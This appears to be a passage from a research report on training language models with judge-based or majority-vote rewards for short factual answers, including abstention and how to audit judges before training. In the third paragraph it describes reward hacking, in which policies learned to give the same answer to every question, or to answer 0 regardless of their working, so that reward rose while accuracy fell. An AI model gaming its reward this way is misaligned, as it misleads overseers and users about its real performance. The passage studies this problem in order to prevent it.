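Since little of a grader's knowledge carried over to new questions, Yue and Vance tried a grader with no outside knowledge. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the policy before training it. If at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the answer key. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". The method needs no judge, and it needs labels only to check the 20-answer threshold.

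Across the six pairings of two policies and three collections, the average true reward was 0.2 points below that of the answer key, with a 95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above. The Qwen policy refused to answer for only 9% of the former-state capitals it knew, and Llama for 11%. A stricter vote, which required all 32 samples to agree, raised these figures to 24% and 59%. Stronger graders still helped, as the average reward was 2.0 points higher with Sonnet than with the policy's own vote, and 3.1 points higher with the judge that had the reference answer.

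The vote fell clearly short in one pairing, Qwen on TriviaQA, where it scored 3.4 points below the answer key. The policy was overconfident there. When 20 to 25 of its samples agreed, they were right only 47% of the time, so the vote rewarded answers where "I don't know" would have been better. Raising the cut to 27 brought the reward back to the answer key's level. Finding the right cut requires a labelled sample, and 100 labels give only a rough estimate, mostly between 15 and 31 for this pairing.

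It also matters that the vote in the trivia runs was taken before training, so the policy couldn't raise its reward by changing the vote. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) instead took a new majority vote from the policy at every step of training on mathematics. At first the policy improved about as fast as it did with correct labels. On the hardest of three training sets, accuracy began to fall after 400 to 600 steps, while the reward jumped. The policy had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every question, which guaranteed agreement with the vote. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows a policy that answered 0 to unrelated science questions, even though its working contained the correct results.

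### Auditing rejections by kind of question

Yue and Vance recommend checking a judge before training begins. The developer collects the answers that the untrained policy gives with high agreement, has the judge score them, and counts the rejections for each kind of question. This needs no labels, because high-agreement answers are mostly right. In their data, the judges at the 35% cut rejected 75% of the high-agreement answers about former states, compared with 39% to 46% of all high-agreement answers. After training, the developer should also break down the policy's refusals by kind of question.

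The audit's results depend on how finely the developer divides the questions. Judges rejected only 18% of Llama's confident right answers about capitals as a single group, the lowest rate of the ten kinds of question examined, because most of those questions concerned familiar countries. Yet on new questions, capitals showed the largest loss beyond what random rejections caused. The count of rejected answers also predicted later refusals poorly at the key-matched cut, where the rank correlation was 0.14, compared with 0.65 at the 35% cut. The key-matched cut produced too few refusals to rank the kinds reliably.

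The experiments cover short factual answers and policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with two to six runs for most conditions. Three smaller policies showed the same pattern more weakly. The finding that knowledge survives also depends on the KL penalty. In two Llama runs without the penalty, training with a lenient judge cut accuracy on new questions from 75% to 39%.

We do not know whether the same thing happens in open-ended writing. As a first step, Yue and Vance had two judges score untrained models' replies to 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests in ten categories. They expected the judges to reject harmless replies mainly in certain categories, but did not find this pattern, so they had no blind spot to test and trained no policy.
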